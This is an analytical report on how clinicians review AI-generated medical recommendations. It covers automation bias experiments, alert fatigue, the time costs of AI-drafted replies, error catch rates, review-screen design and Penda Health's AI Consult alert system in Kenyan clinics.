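An observer who sits with clinicians can see phone calls, interruptions and searches through scanned letters. Observation is expensive, so it usually covers only a few shifts, and clinicians may check more carefully while someone is watching. It makes sense to use logs for volume and timing, observe a few ordinary and busy shifts to find what the logs don't record, and give the questionnaire before and after the agent is introduced.

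### Load and checking in the prescribing experiments

An experiment in electronic prescribing found a great deal of automation bias, but it did not find that busier reviewers relied more on the software.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of training to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of drugs included one that was dangerous for that patient. In three scenarios the software gave no alerts, in three it flagged the dangerous drug, and in three it missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one. To vary the workload, the researchers put three drugs on some lists and eight on others, and interrupted students with a dose calculation in some of the short scenarios.

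Without alerts, students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut this to 8.3%, and incorrect ones raised it to 77.8%. Students also left out the safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios with a false alert, compared with 7.4% without alerts. They had been told that alerts were occasionally wrong and had a drug reference to check against.

Neither the longer lists nor the interruptions had a detectable effect on automation bias. This is only weak evidence that workload is harmless in a hospital. Students missed nearly half the errors even on short lists without alerts, so the easy scenarios may not have been easy enough to reveal a difference. After an interruption, the half-finished order was still on the screen, so students could see where they had stopped. Lyell and colleagues accept that more demanding competing tasks in a clinic might change the result. The students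 were also inexperienced prescribers, and no patient could come to harm.

Load affected how much the students checked. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) reanalysed the experiment's logs, leaving out the interrupted scenarios. Where students opened the drug reference, they spent 34% of their time on it without alerts, 18.2% with correct alerts, and 26.6% with incorrect alerts, when they most needed the reference.

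Students spent 33.6% of their time on short lists consulting the reference, and 19.5% on long ones. Median task times were 2 minutes 45 seconds and 5 minutes 25 seconds, so by a rough calculation they spent about a minute looking things up for each list, even though the long lists had five more drugs. They behaved as if they had a fixed amount of time for checking. If clinicians do the same, increasing the queue from 60 to 72 recommendations may add very little checking in total.

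The task times are a poor guide to how long a careful check takes, because the students opened no reference in more than a third of scenarios. Of the participants who received incorrect alerts, 46% missed the dangerous drug despite opening the page that would have revealed it. Hospital logs showing that doctors opened the kidney result therefore don't prove that they checked it carefully.

An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that students who missed errors had a lower cognitive load than those who caught them. An issue brief from AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, links cognitive overload to errors and to default thinking. Both can be true, since overloaded people make mistakes and people who have stopped checking don't feel much load. A drop in NASA-TLX workload scores after an agent arrives could therefore mean that the agent has made reviewers'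 work easier or that they are checking less. The hospital can only tell which by looking at the logs and at how many errors reviewers catch.

### Overrides and repeated alerts

Studies of alert fatigue give a better idea of what happens as requests for attention increase. Most of the older ones concern simple rule-based alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and 2013. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 care reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year, and accepted about a fifth of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

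Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each reminder for every additional reminder per visit. At that rate, two more reminders per visit would cut acceptance by about half. About a quarter of reminders were repeats to the same clinician about the same patient in the same year, and each increase of five percentage points in that share was associated with a 10% fall in acceptance.

The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference. An annual total is a poor measure of how rushed someone is on a given afternoon, so this result does not rule out harm from time pressure. Ancker and colleagues also followed six new reminders to test whether clinicians gradually tire of a new alert, and did not find the steady decline they had expected.

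*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers alerts that warn when a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, and the yearly override rate stayed between 34% and 40%. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had used such painkillers before but, judging by the published counts, only about 4% of the others. Clinicians probably learn little from a warning about a drug the patient has already taken.

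*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) notes that override rates can exceed 90% and argues that overriding can become a habit. The steady rates for the painkiller alerts and the six New York reminders don't rule out such a habit, since it could have formed on other alerts years earlier.

An override can also mean that the clinician has decided to do something else first. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a 2025 study of a blood pressure alert for people with chronic kidney disease, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. Their most common reasons were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are good reasons, but each creates later work that is left out of a review budget if an override is counted as only a few seconds.

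Some of the demand for review is unnecessary. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a warning that appears when a physician opens the medication review before the pharmacist has finished. Correcting the trigger would fix this, whereas extra review time would be wasted. An agent creates similar waste if, with no change in the record, it repeats a recommendation the doctor has already rejected. If a quarter of the 72 recommendations in the busier service were such repeats, spread evenly across the tiers, removing them would cut review from 50.4 minutes to 37.8.

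Newer AI tools have not clearly solved the problem. In one study that Gong and colleagues reviewed, an AI alert for sepsis in a children's emergency department raised the average NASA-TLX workload score from 43 to 57. In two simulations, other decision-support tools lowered workload. One roughly halved doctors' mental demand, and the other, for massive blood transfusion, lowered the score from 64.5 with paper guidance to 57.1. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on decision support and workload as very low. The results may differ partly because of who starts the exchange, since an alert interrupts clinicians whether or not they want help.

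### Do drafts save the reviewer time?

Healthcare staff in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* expected agents to take over routine tasks and ease time pressure. Drafts save typing, but someone has to read every one, including those they discard, so the average time saved per draft is

u × (w − e) − r

where u is the share of drafts the clinician uses, w is the time to write from scratch, e is the time to edit a used draft, and r is the time to read a draft and decide whether to use it. Suppose, for illustration, that writing a reply takes 70 seconds, editing takes 40 and reading the draft takes 10. If clinicians use 20% of drafts, each draft costs them 4 seconds on average. They break even when they use a third.

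Several studies have timed how long clinicians take to answer patient messages when they are given drafted replies. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, examined 10,679 replies by 122 physicians in San Diego in 2023. They randomly assigned 52 volunteers to receive drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who had no drafts. They used the EHR log to measure read time, from selecting a message to starting a reply, and reply time, from starting the reply to sending it.

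Read time rose by 21.8%, and replies became 17.9% longer. Reply time fell by 5.9%, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. In the group that started immediately, the median read time rose from 26 seconds to 31, while the median reply time fell from 70 seconds to 60 and then rose to 65. At best, the drafts moved a few seconds from writing to reading. The physicians liked them for other reasons, such as a kinder tone.

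Other hospitals had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a Stanford pilot in which 162 clinicians used 20% of the drafts. Their reading, writing and overall reply times did not change, but their scores for task load and work exhaustion fell significantly. Clinicians at two other sites used 12% and 17.5% of drafts. In a follow-up that also included nurses, the share at the second site was 35.8%.

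These studies tested GPT-4, which is now an old model. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies from 2023 to 2025 and still reports low use, edits to nearly every draft and inconsistent time savings. Newer models may well write drafts that clinicians use more often, but clinicians will still need time to read each draft and check it against the record.

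Stanford's MedAgentBrief, which is closer to the agents in question, drafts a summary of a patient's hospital stay in several steps, going through the notes in order, cross-checking them and adding citations. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) tested the method on the notes of 30 past patients, so it could not show how the method would affect a physician's working day. A ten-week pilot with the model Gemini 2.5 Pro followed. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, a news report on a paper in *JAMA Network Open*, 11 hospital physicians received 1,274 drafts by secure email. The drafts covered 384 discharges, and the physicians used them in 57% of those discharges.

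Clinicians saved an average of 2.9 minutes per discharge summary, which was not statistically significant. Yet more than 65% thought they had saved time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. A hospital that relied on a survey would have badly overestimated the time saved.

The agent wrote new drafts every night, more than three for each discharge. If the saving applied to all 384 discharges, it would be about 52 seconds per draft. Physicians could easily have spent that time reading drafts on days when the patient wasn't discharged, and an EHR log would not record time spent reading them in email.

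Average scores for work exhaustion fell from 1.75 to 1.20, which the researchers considered clinically meaningful. They concluded that the main benefit was a lighter mental load, because refining a text is less tiring than starting from a blank page. That is plausible, but of the ten physicians who answered the survey, three reported a higher cognitive load and two had higher burnout scores. The drafts made the work harder for these physicians even though the average improved, and the study covered too few physicians, all on one unit, to show who is likely to be affected this way. Some of the relief could also have come from checking the drafts less, even though physicians found omissions and inaccuracies in them.

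The best case for time savings comes from software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. In a randomised trial of 238 physicians that Gong and colleagues include, one such product cut documentation time by 9.5%, while another made no significant difference. Both reduced task load. Physicians can check these notes largely from memory because they have just heard the conversation, but a doctor reviewing an anticoagulant order that an agent assembled from years of records can't.

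So far, then, there is evidence that drafts can make work feel easier, but only weak evidence that they save reviewers time. In the opinion article *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) argues that hospitals add "verification work" when they introduce AI without removing any existing tasks, and that they should decide what to remove before they introduce the tool. For the invented service, this means finding the 45 minutes by taking other work away from the physicians. If the hospital's own measurements show that drafts save time on writing orders, it can add that time to the time budget, but it should not shorten the 4-minute review in the meantime.

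## Helping clinicians catch wrong recommendations

A physician who has four minutes to review an anticoagulant order can still sign a wrong one. How often that happens depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject or correct before they take effect. Researchers usually study the catch rate by planting errors in the advice, and in most experiments clinicians miss many of the errors.

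### How many errors get past reviewers

Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from OpenAI's language model ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate a model's output. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

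In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The score covered the diagnoses they considered, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps they proposed. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the first-choice diagnosis was 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

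A single wrong recommendation probably lowered scores more than these averages suggest, since half of the cases in the flawed group contained no error. If the advice in those cases did no harm, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in each of the other three. Some physicians may not have seen the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

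Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial shows only that trained physicians still did worse when given wrong advice.

Older experiments found much the same. *From model failure to system harm* reports that systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points in a 2023 randomised study of 457 clinicians. In another 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each image was shown with a rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. These ratings were correct for the first ten mammograms, to establish trust, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

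Sánchez reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions themselves, so the study has not dated as a test of a 2023 model would have.

The evidence on how well experience protects reviewers is less clear. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of breast scans with an AI estimate of cancer risk. When the estimate was deliberately wrong, the accuracy of junior residents' management decisions fell from 77.3% to 45.3%, while senior residents' accuracy hardly changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. But each group had only ten residents, and the wrong estimates were off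 by at least 33 percentage points, an error that someone who knows the field could hardly miss. It makes sense to give first anticoagulant orders to experienced reviewers, but they may still miss errors.

Diagnosing a written case is also different from approving a draft. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested a task closer to an agent reviewer's job by giving primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Some of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PcMED Project's digest of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. A hospital without its own figures would do better to assume that reviewers catch about a third of erroneous drafts than that they catch nearly all of them.

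Reviewers also miss problems that the software failed to flag. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez includes, ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and its cases included unusually many AI errors, but it suggests that clinicians may miss a drug interaction when an anticoagulant draft lists none.

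Incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert. Labeling advice as "AI-generated" therefore probably won't protect anyone.

### Judging the case before seeing the draft

A clinician who has read the agent's choice of drug and dose can't easily assess the patient independently. One remedy is to hide the agent's recommendation until the clinician has entered a choice. If the two agree, their agreement is stronger evidence that the choice is right because the agent didn't influence the clinician, and if they disagree, the clinician knows what to check. The agent must not see the clinician's choice either, because a model that answers second tends to repeat what the clinician said, as in the follow-up analysis that Amoei and colleagues cite.

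*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. Physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first. Greater deference does not necessarily lead to more errors, because deferring to good advice is helpful.

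People who have their own opinion can still be misled by bad advice. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a study of 185 medical students, 65 became more accurate after using a chatbot and 26 became less accurate. The students could not tell whether the chatbot had helped or harmed them, so a hospital can't find out whether an agent helps its reviewers by asking them.

The main drawback is that a doctor who has to work out the drug and dose first saves little time by having an agent draft them. This is acceptable for the six full reviews each physician does a day in the invented service, but probably not for the 18 brief ones.

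Cognitive forcing refers to design features that interrupt a quick approval and make the user think. For example, the approve button might stay inactive until the doctor enters the date of the latest kidney result. Asking doctors for their own choice before they see the recommendation is a demanding form of cognitive forcing.

The evidence for cognitive forcing in clinical review is limited. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complex cases with language models. The clinicians mostly scanned the answer for a single cue that confirmed their view, then moved on. They engaged more deeply when the tool took the role of a specialist who needed a formal clinical note, perhaps because writing the note made them think the case through. However, this qualitative study did not measure whether the clinicians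 caught more errors.

Forced steps can also become a habit, just as dismissing alerts can. A doctor who has to type the same date 24 times a day will soon do it without thinking. It seems best to reserve such steps for full reviews and to ask a question whose answer matters to the order.

Clinicians usually have to explain more when they reject advice than when they approve it, so in full reviews the screen could include a field for a short reason for either decision. In a 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites, Sokol recommends that clinicians be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation without relying on the fact that the system produced it, and that they record their reasons.

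### Source data and explanations

People defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of generative AI in medical education. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that this may explain why AI helps more in breast screening than in open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a flagged spot by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one.

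If this is right, the review screen should make the recommendation as easy as possible to check. For the anticoagulant order, it would show the latest kidney result, its date, the patient's weight and the current medicines next to the dose, with a link to the guideline passage. It would also list the information the agent did not have, such as "no weight recorded since last year" or "one scanned letter not read". This list may well be more valuable than the information shown, because a doctor can't spot a missing fact by checking the ones on the screen.

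None of the studies above trialled such a screen. Many students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues opened the right page and still missed the dangerous drug, so access to the facts is not enough by itself. Layout may make some difference, since clinicians in the study by Rahdari and colleagues found it easier to criticise reasoning in a visual display than in text. They also disliked probabilities and nested screens.

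Explanations are supposed to help in another way, by exposing a bad recommendation through its bad reasons. An explanation might be a heat map over a scan, a list of the factors that counted most, or a paragraph of prose. The results so far are disappointing:

- In the study of 457 clinicians, image-based explanations did not significantly protect users from following incorrect advice.
- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, includes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw highlighted image regions. The second increase was not statistically significant.
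- In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an experiment on sepsis treatment from 2023, how useful doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with how far they followed the advice.

Some studies find that explanations have benefits, but they often measure something other than whether clinicians catch wrong recommendations. In the imaging review, 118 people rated one type of explanation higher than two others for understanding, trust and satisfaction. None were experts, and more trust helps only if the advice is reliable.

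Many explanations come from a separate calculation made after the prediction. Sánchez notes that they only approximate what the model did, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. The reviewer also needs to check any prose rationale from a language model. If the agent calculated a dose from an old kidney result, its rationale may cite that result accurately, and the doctor will see the problem only if the screen also shows the newer result.

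### Withholding unreliable advice

The agent could also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong, so that the doctor does not see it and follow it. *From model failure to system harm* cites a strategy that reduced automation bias by withholding some recommendations, but gives no figures.

Withholding helps only if clinicians do better without the advice than with it. Suppose u is their accuracy without advice, a is their accuracy with correct advice, b is their accuracy with wrong advice, and p is the chance that the advice is correct. Showing the advice improves average accuracy if

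p × a + (1 − p) × b > u

which means that p must be greater than (u − b) / (a − b).

The students in the prescribing experiment avoided the dangerous drug in 50.9% of scenarios without alerts, 91.7% with correct alerts and 22.2% with incorrect ones. Showing them an alert would have been worthwhile if it had more than a 41% chance of being correct. A more capable reviewer needs more reliable advice. For example, a hypothetical reviewer who is right 90% of the time without advice, 97% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice would benefit only from advice with more than an 81% chance of being correct.

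So a hospital could reasonably withhold more drafts from its consultants than from its junior doctors, although consultants are also better at resisting bad ones. The formula treats all errors as equally serious and requires a reliable estimate of p. Tests by Chatrath and colleagues showed that an agent's own confidence score may not provide one. A simple rule, such as "no anticoagulant draft without a recent kidney result", is easier to check.

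The screen has to show clearly when the agent has withheld a recommendation. Otherwise a doctor may take the missing draft to mean that the patient needs no treatment, much as the breast-screening readers found fewer cancers when the AI gave no prompt. A message such as "No recommendation: kidney result out of date" also shows the doctor what needs updating.

### The traffic-light trial

The most direct trial evidence is for a warning from other models, which Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. A nudge is a design feature that steers people towards a choice without restricting their options.

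The researchers randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Both groups assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light.

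Three models produced the rating. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the tests.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident. Even then, the standard safety warning stayed on the screen.

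Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% average 75%, so the light is red. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 50% average 83%, so it is orange, despite the one low rating. A hospital that copied the design might want to turn the light red whenever any model gives a very low rating.

Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning, and the group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is promising for a simple addition to a screen, but the estimate is imprecise. The true benefit could be barely noticeable or nearly as large as the harm in the 2025 trial. Subtracting 7.6 from that trial's 14.0 would be a mistake because the two trials used different models and made different comparisons.

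The 7.6-point gain is an average over correct and flawed cases, so the physicians may have caught more errors, made better use of correct advice, or both. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on those cases. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show whether the light would work without the accuracy figure.

A more serious concern is that the light may not turn red for errors an agent makes by itself. The researchers planted the errors in this trial, and those may be fairly easy for other models to recognise. When an agent goes wrong unprompted, a second model that learned from similar text may make the same mistake, a problem Amoei and colleagues describe as shared errors. One of the three rating models, GPT-5.1, was from the same family as the model it rated. The light could also be green if none of the models has read the scanned letter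 about the patient's antibiotic.

### Planted errors and routine work

Half of the recommendations in the traffic-light trial's cases were wrong, as were 12 of the 40 test ratings in the mammography experiment. A hospital would soon stop using an agent that was wrong that often. In routine work, a reviewer might see dozens of good drafts before a bad one, and the catch rate could be lower because the reviewer has stopped expecting errors. It could also be higher, because doctors care more about a real patient than a written case and can phone the patient or ask a pharmacist. Trials with many planted errors show that clinicians can be misled and that a remedy might help, but a hospital can't work out its own catch rate from them.

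Warnings also become less informative when errors are rare. Suppose a traffic light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, 89% of red lights are justified. In the invented service, with 480 recommendations a day and an assumed error rate of 3%, the light would turn red about 58 times a day, and only 20% of those warnings would be justified. Physicians might soon learn to ignore them, and a session of six cases could not reveal this.

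Studies of routine care are therefore valuable even when their designs are weaker. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites an older study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary anticoagulants and heart-rhythm drugs. Clinicians therefore caught about 75% of the errors, a far higher share than in the drafted-message study, perhaps because a doctor can check the trace at a glance.

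Language models have had less scrutiny of this kind. *From model failure to system harm* reports that reviewers identified actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 encounters at 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. Of these recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared in the final notes. Some clinicians may have reached the same wrong conclusion on their own, so the remaining 42% is not an exact measure of how often clinicians caught the model's errors. The reviewers also found 118 encounters in which an existing risk to the patient had been fully mitigated.

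*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in live care, reports a more reassuring result. The researchers could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians without it, and took this as evidence that physicians were not copying its output. But the comparison did not isolate cases in which the chatbot was wrong. If its output was mostly right, the notes would look similar whether or not physicians had checked it.

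### A higher catch rate or fewer errors

Suppose that 3% of the invented service's 480 daily recommendations are wrong and that physicians review all of them. The number of errors that get through is

n × e × (1 − k)

where n is the number of recommendations, e is the error rate and k is the catch rate. With a catch rate of 60%, 14.4 errors arrive each day and 5.8 get through. The table shows what happens when the rates change. All of its figures are illustrative.

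| Error rate | Catch rate | Errors arriving per day | Errors getting through per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33%, as in the drafted-message study | 14.4 | 9.6 |
| 3% | 60% | 14.4 | 5.8 |
| 3% | 80% | 14.4 | 2.9 |
| 1.5% | 60% | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| 1.5% | 80% | 7.2 | 1.4 |

Halving the agent's error rate reduces uncaught errors as much as raising the catch rate from 60% to 80%. None of the remedies above has reliably raised the catch rate that much. The traffic-light trial's 7.6-point gain was in a reasoning score, and the gain in errors caught may be larger or smaller. A hospital may find it easier to reduce the agent's errors, for instance by limiting it to the types of order it handles well or by blocking drafts when a key result is missing.

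Reducing errors also helps when no one reviews a recommendation in time. Under the service's review tiers, physicians check only 192 of the 480 recommendations before they take effect. If errors are equally common in every tier, 8.6 of the 14.4 errors are among the other 288 recommendations, and a better review screen would not catch them. These errors should be minor if the hospital assigned the tiers well.

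However, reviewers may become less careful as the agent improves. If the error rate halved but physicians then caught only 20% of errors, 5.8 would still get through each day, as many as before. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because an update is likely to remove the obvious ones first. The hospital should therefore measure the catch rate again after each major improvement to the agent.

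### The cost of rejecting good advice

Catch rate doesn't account for correct recommendations that reviewers reject, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect one. In the hypothetical service, 465.6 recommendations a day are correct. If physicians wrongly reject 2% of them, patients miss out on 9.3 good recommendations a day, which is more than the 5.8 errors that get through.

Physicians seem to turn down good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One explanation they proposed is that physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The trial did not test this, and poor prompting may have contributed as much.

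Medical Economics, a trade magazine for physicians, reports that about three quarters of studies on the subject found algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even when told it is more accurate. It is strongest among highly trained experts. The scepticism that protected senior residents from wrong risk estimates could therefore also lead them to reject correct ones.

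Suppose a new warning raises the catch rate from 60% to 80% but also doubles wrongful rejections from 2% to 4%. Physicians would catch 2.9 more errors a day but reject 9.3 more good recommendations, about three wrongful rejections for each extra error caught. For a first anticoagulant order, the warning may be worthwhile if a rejection leads to a phone call and a corrected order that afternoon, but not if the patient goes home without treatment and has a stroke. A hospital testing a new screen should therefore include both correct and wrong recommendations, and count wrongful rejections as well as missed errors.

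### A checklist for the review screen

In its guidance, the FDA already asks developers to show the relevant patient facts and any missing inputs. The checklist below adds the other features discussed above. "Trial support" means that the feature improved clinicians' decisions or reduced their over-reliance in a controlled study.

| Feature | For the anticoagulant order | Trial support |
|---|---|---|
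| The clinician's own choice comes first (full review only) | The doctor enters a drug and dose before the draft appears. | Partial. Physicians deferred more when they saw the advice first, but this does not show how many more errors they would catch. |
| Source facts appear beside the draft | The kidney result, weight and current medicines are visible with their dates, without opening another screen. | None yet. The case for it is that easier checks should reduce deference. |
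| Missing, old and unread inputs are at the top | "No weight recorded since last year. One scanned letter not read." | None yet. |
| The agent withholds unreliable drafts and displays the reason | "No recommendation: kidney result out of date." | Partial for withholding, none for displaying the reason. |
| Other models rate the recommendation, next to the agent's usual accuracy | A red light prompts a closer look. A green light does not shorten a full review. | Yes, from one trial of both cues together, in written cases with many planted errors. |
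| The agent's explanation comes after the source facts | The doctor opens the rationale after checking the dose. | None for explanations as a safeguard. Studies found no significant protection. |
| A question interrupts quick approval (full review only) | "Has the patient started any new medicines?" | None yet in clinical review. |
| Approving and rejecting take equal effort | Both need one click and, for full reviews, a short reason. | None yet. |

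## Placing recommendations at the right point in clinical work

A warning about an anticoagulant dose does little good if it appears after the patient has left for the pharmacy. It may be just as useless if it appears before the doctor has chosen a drug. Hospitals can time an agent's advice in four main ways.

| Timing | When the clinician can still change course | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | Any time before the order goes out, but only if the clinician thinks to ask | The clinician has to stop, ask and wait. |
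| Background check | While the clinician is still writing, if the response arrives within seconds | A glance at an icon, which a busy clinician may miss. |
| Interruption | Just before the next step, which the software blocks until the clinician responds | A break in concentration and, if it happens too often, alert fatigue. |
| Later review in a queue | Until the reviewer approves, as long as nobody has told the patient or acted | No interruption, but the patient waits and the reviewer can't examine them. |

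Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried the first three with a single tool, AI Consult. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to comment on clinicians' notes and doesn't draft orders. Its users are clinical officers, who provide most primary care in Kenya after three years of training and a one-year internship.

### Why clinicians didn't ask for advice

The first version of Penda Health's decision-support tool, launched in February 2024, required clinicians to press a button in the EHR, choose what they wanted feedback on and wait for the response. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that it reached only about 60% of visits. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) attributes this to clinicians having to interrupt the visit to request help.

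Advice given only on request also tends to miss mistakes that the doctor doesn't suspect. A doctor who has forgotten to check a patient's kidney function, for example, has no particular reason to ask for advice.

Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases, rated 85 of the responses 4 or 5 out of 5, and found none unsafe. It also found many cases in which clinicians did not act on correct, usable advice, so poor advice was probably not the main problem.

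### Finding the right moment

In January 2025, Penda introduced a second version that ran the check automatically. The developers first tried running it only when a clinician sent the patient elsewhere, such as to the laboratory or pharmacy. The clinician could still cancel the order at that point, but had often explained the next steps to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking them back.

After several attempts, Penda settled on a trigger called "focus out". When a clinician finishes typing in an important field (chief complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis or medications) and clicks elsewhere, the EHR sends the notes so far to the model while the clinician carries on working. For an anticoagulant, the check would run once the doctor had entered the drug, ideally before they explained it to the patient, so the doctor would have made their own choice before seeing any advice.

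Recommendations come at the right point only if clinicians write their notes during the visit. Some at Penda wrote them afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicines. Penda coached them to write as they went, which was a major change for some.

Testing also exposed a loop of repeated alerts. If a red alert about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was halfway through the clinical notes, the software treated the click acknowledging it as a sign that the notes were ready to check. It then sent the half-written notes to the model, which could find gaps and raise another red alert, repeating the cycle. The engineers fixed this by no longer counting an acknowledgment as a trigger for a check.

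### Green, yellow and red

The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a checkmark and means the model flagged no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can then leave their decision unchanged. The threshold between yellow and red determines how often AI Consult interrupts the clinician.

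The first design had only the red pop-ups. Penda added yellow for less serious problems. It added green because clinicians who saw no alert were waiting in case one was coming.

Penda set the thresholds by defining each colour in the model's instructions and giving examples. At first, incomplete patient histories set off many red alerts. The criticism was reasonable, but acting on all of it would have required too drastic a change in how clinicians took notes, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Missing vital signs stayed red because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. A hospital using an agent will also have to decide which correct criticisms are worth an interruption.

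Interruptions remained common. In the 2025 rollout, AI Consult gave a red response on its first check of at least one part of the notes in 35% to 45% of the visits where it was used. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour. At that pace, roughly two or three visits an hour would set off a pop-up.

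Njeri also describes a yellow response with advice to check the heart of a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She finds the advice helpful about half the time, so a bell she could ignore was a reasonable choice for most yellow responses, but ignoring this one would have been a serious mistake.

The colours were only a rough guide to whether care was right. Independent physicians found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits where the last response on diagnosis was red, 35.3% where it was yellow and 20.5% where it was green. They found treatment errors in 33.6% of visits where the last response on treatment was green, so a green checkmark isn't reliable enough for a clinician to treat as a second sign-off.

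### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and logged the responses it would have shown, so Penda could compare the two groups' "left in red" rates, the share of visits in which the final response on any part of the notes was red.

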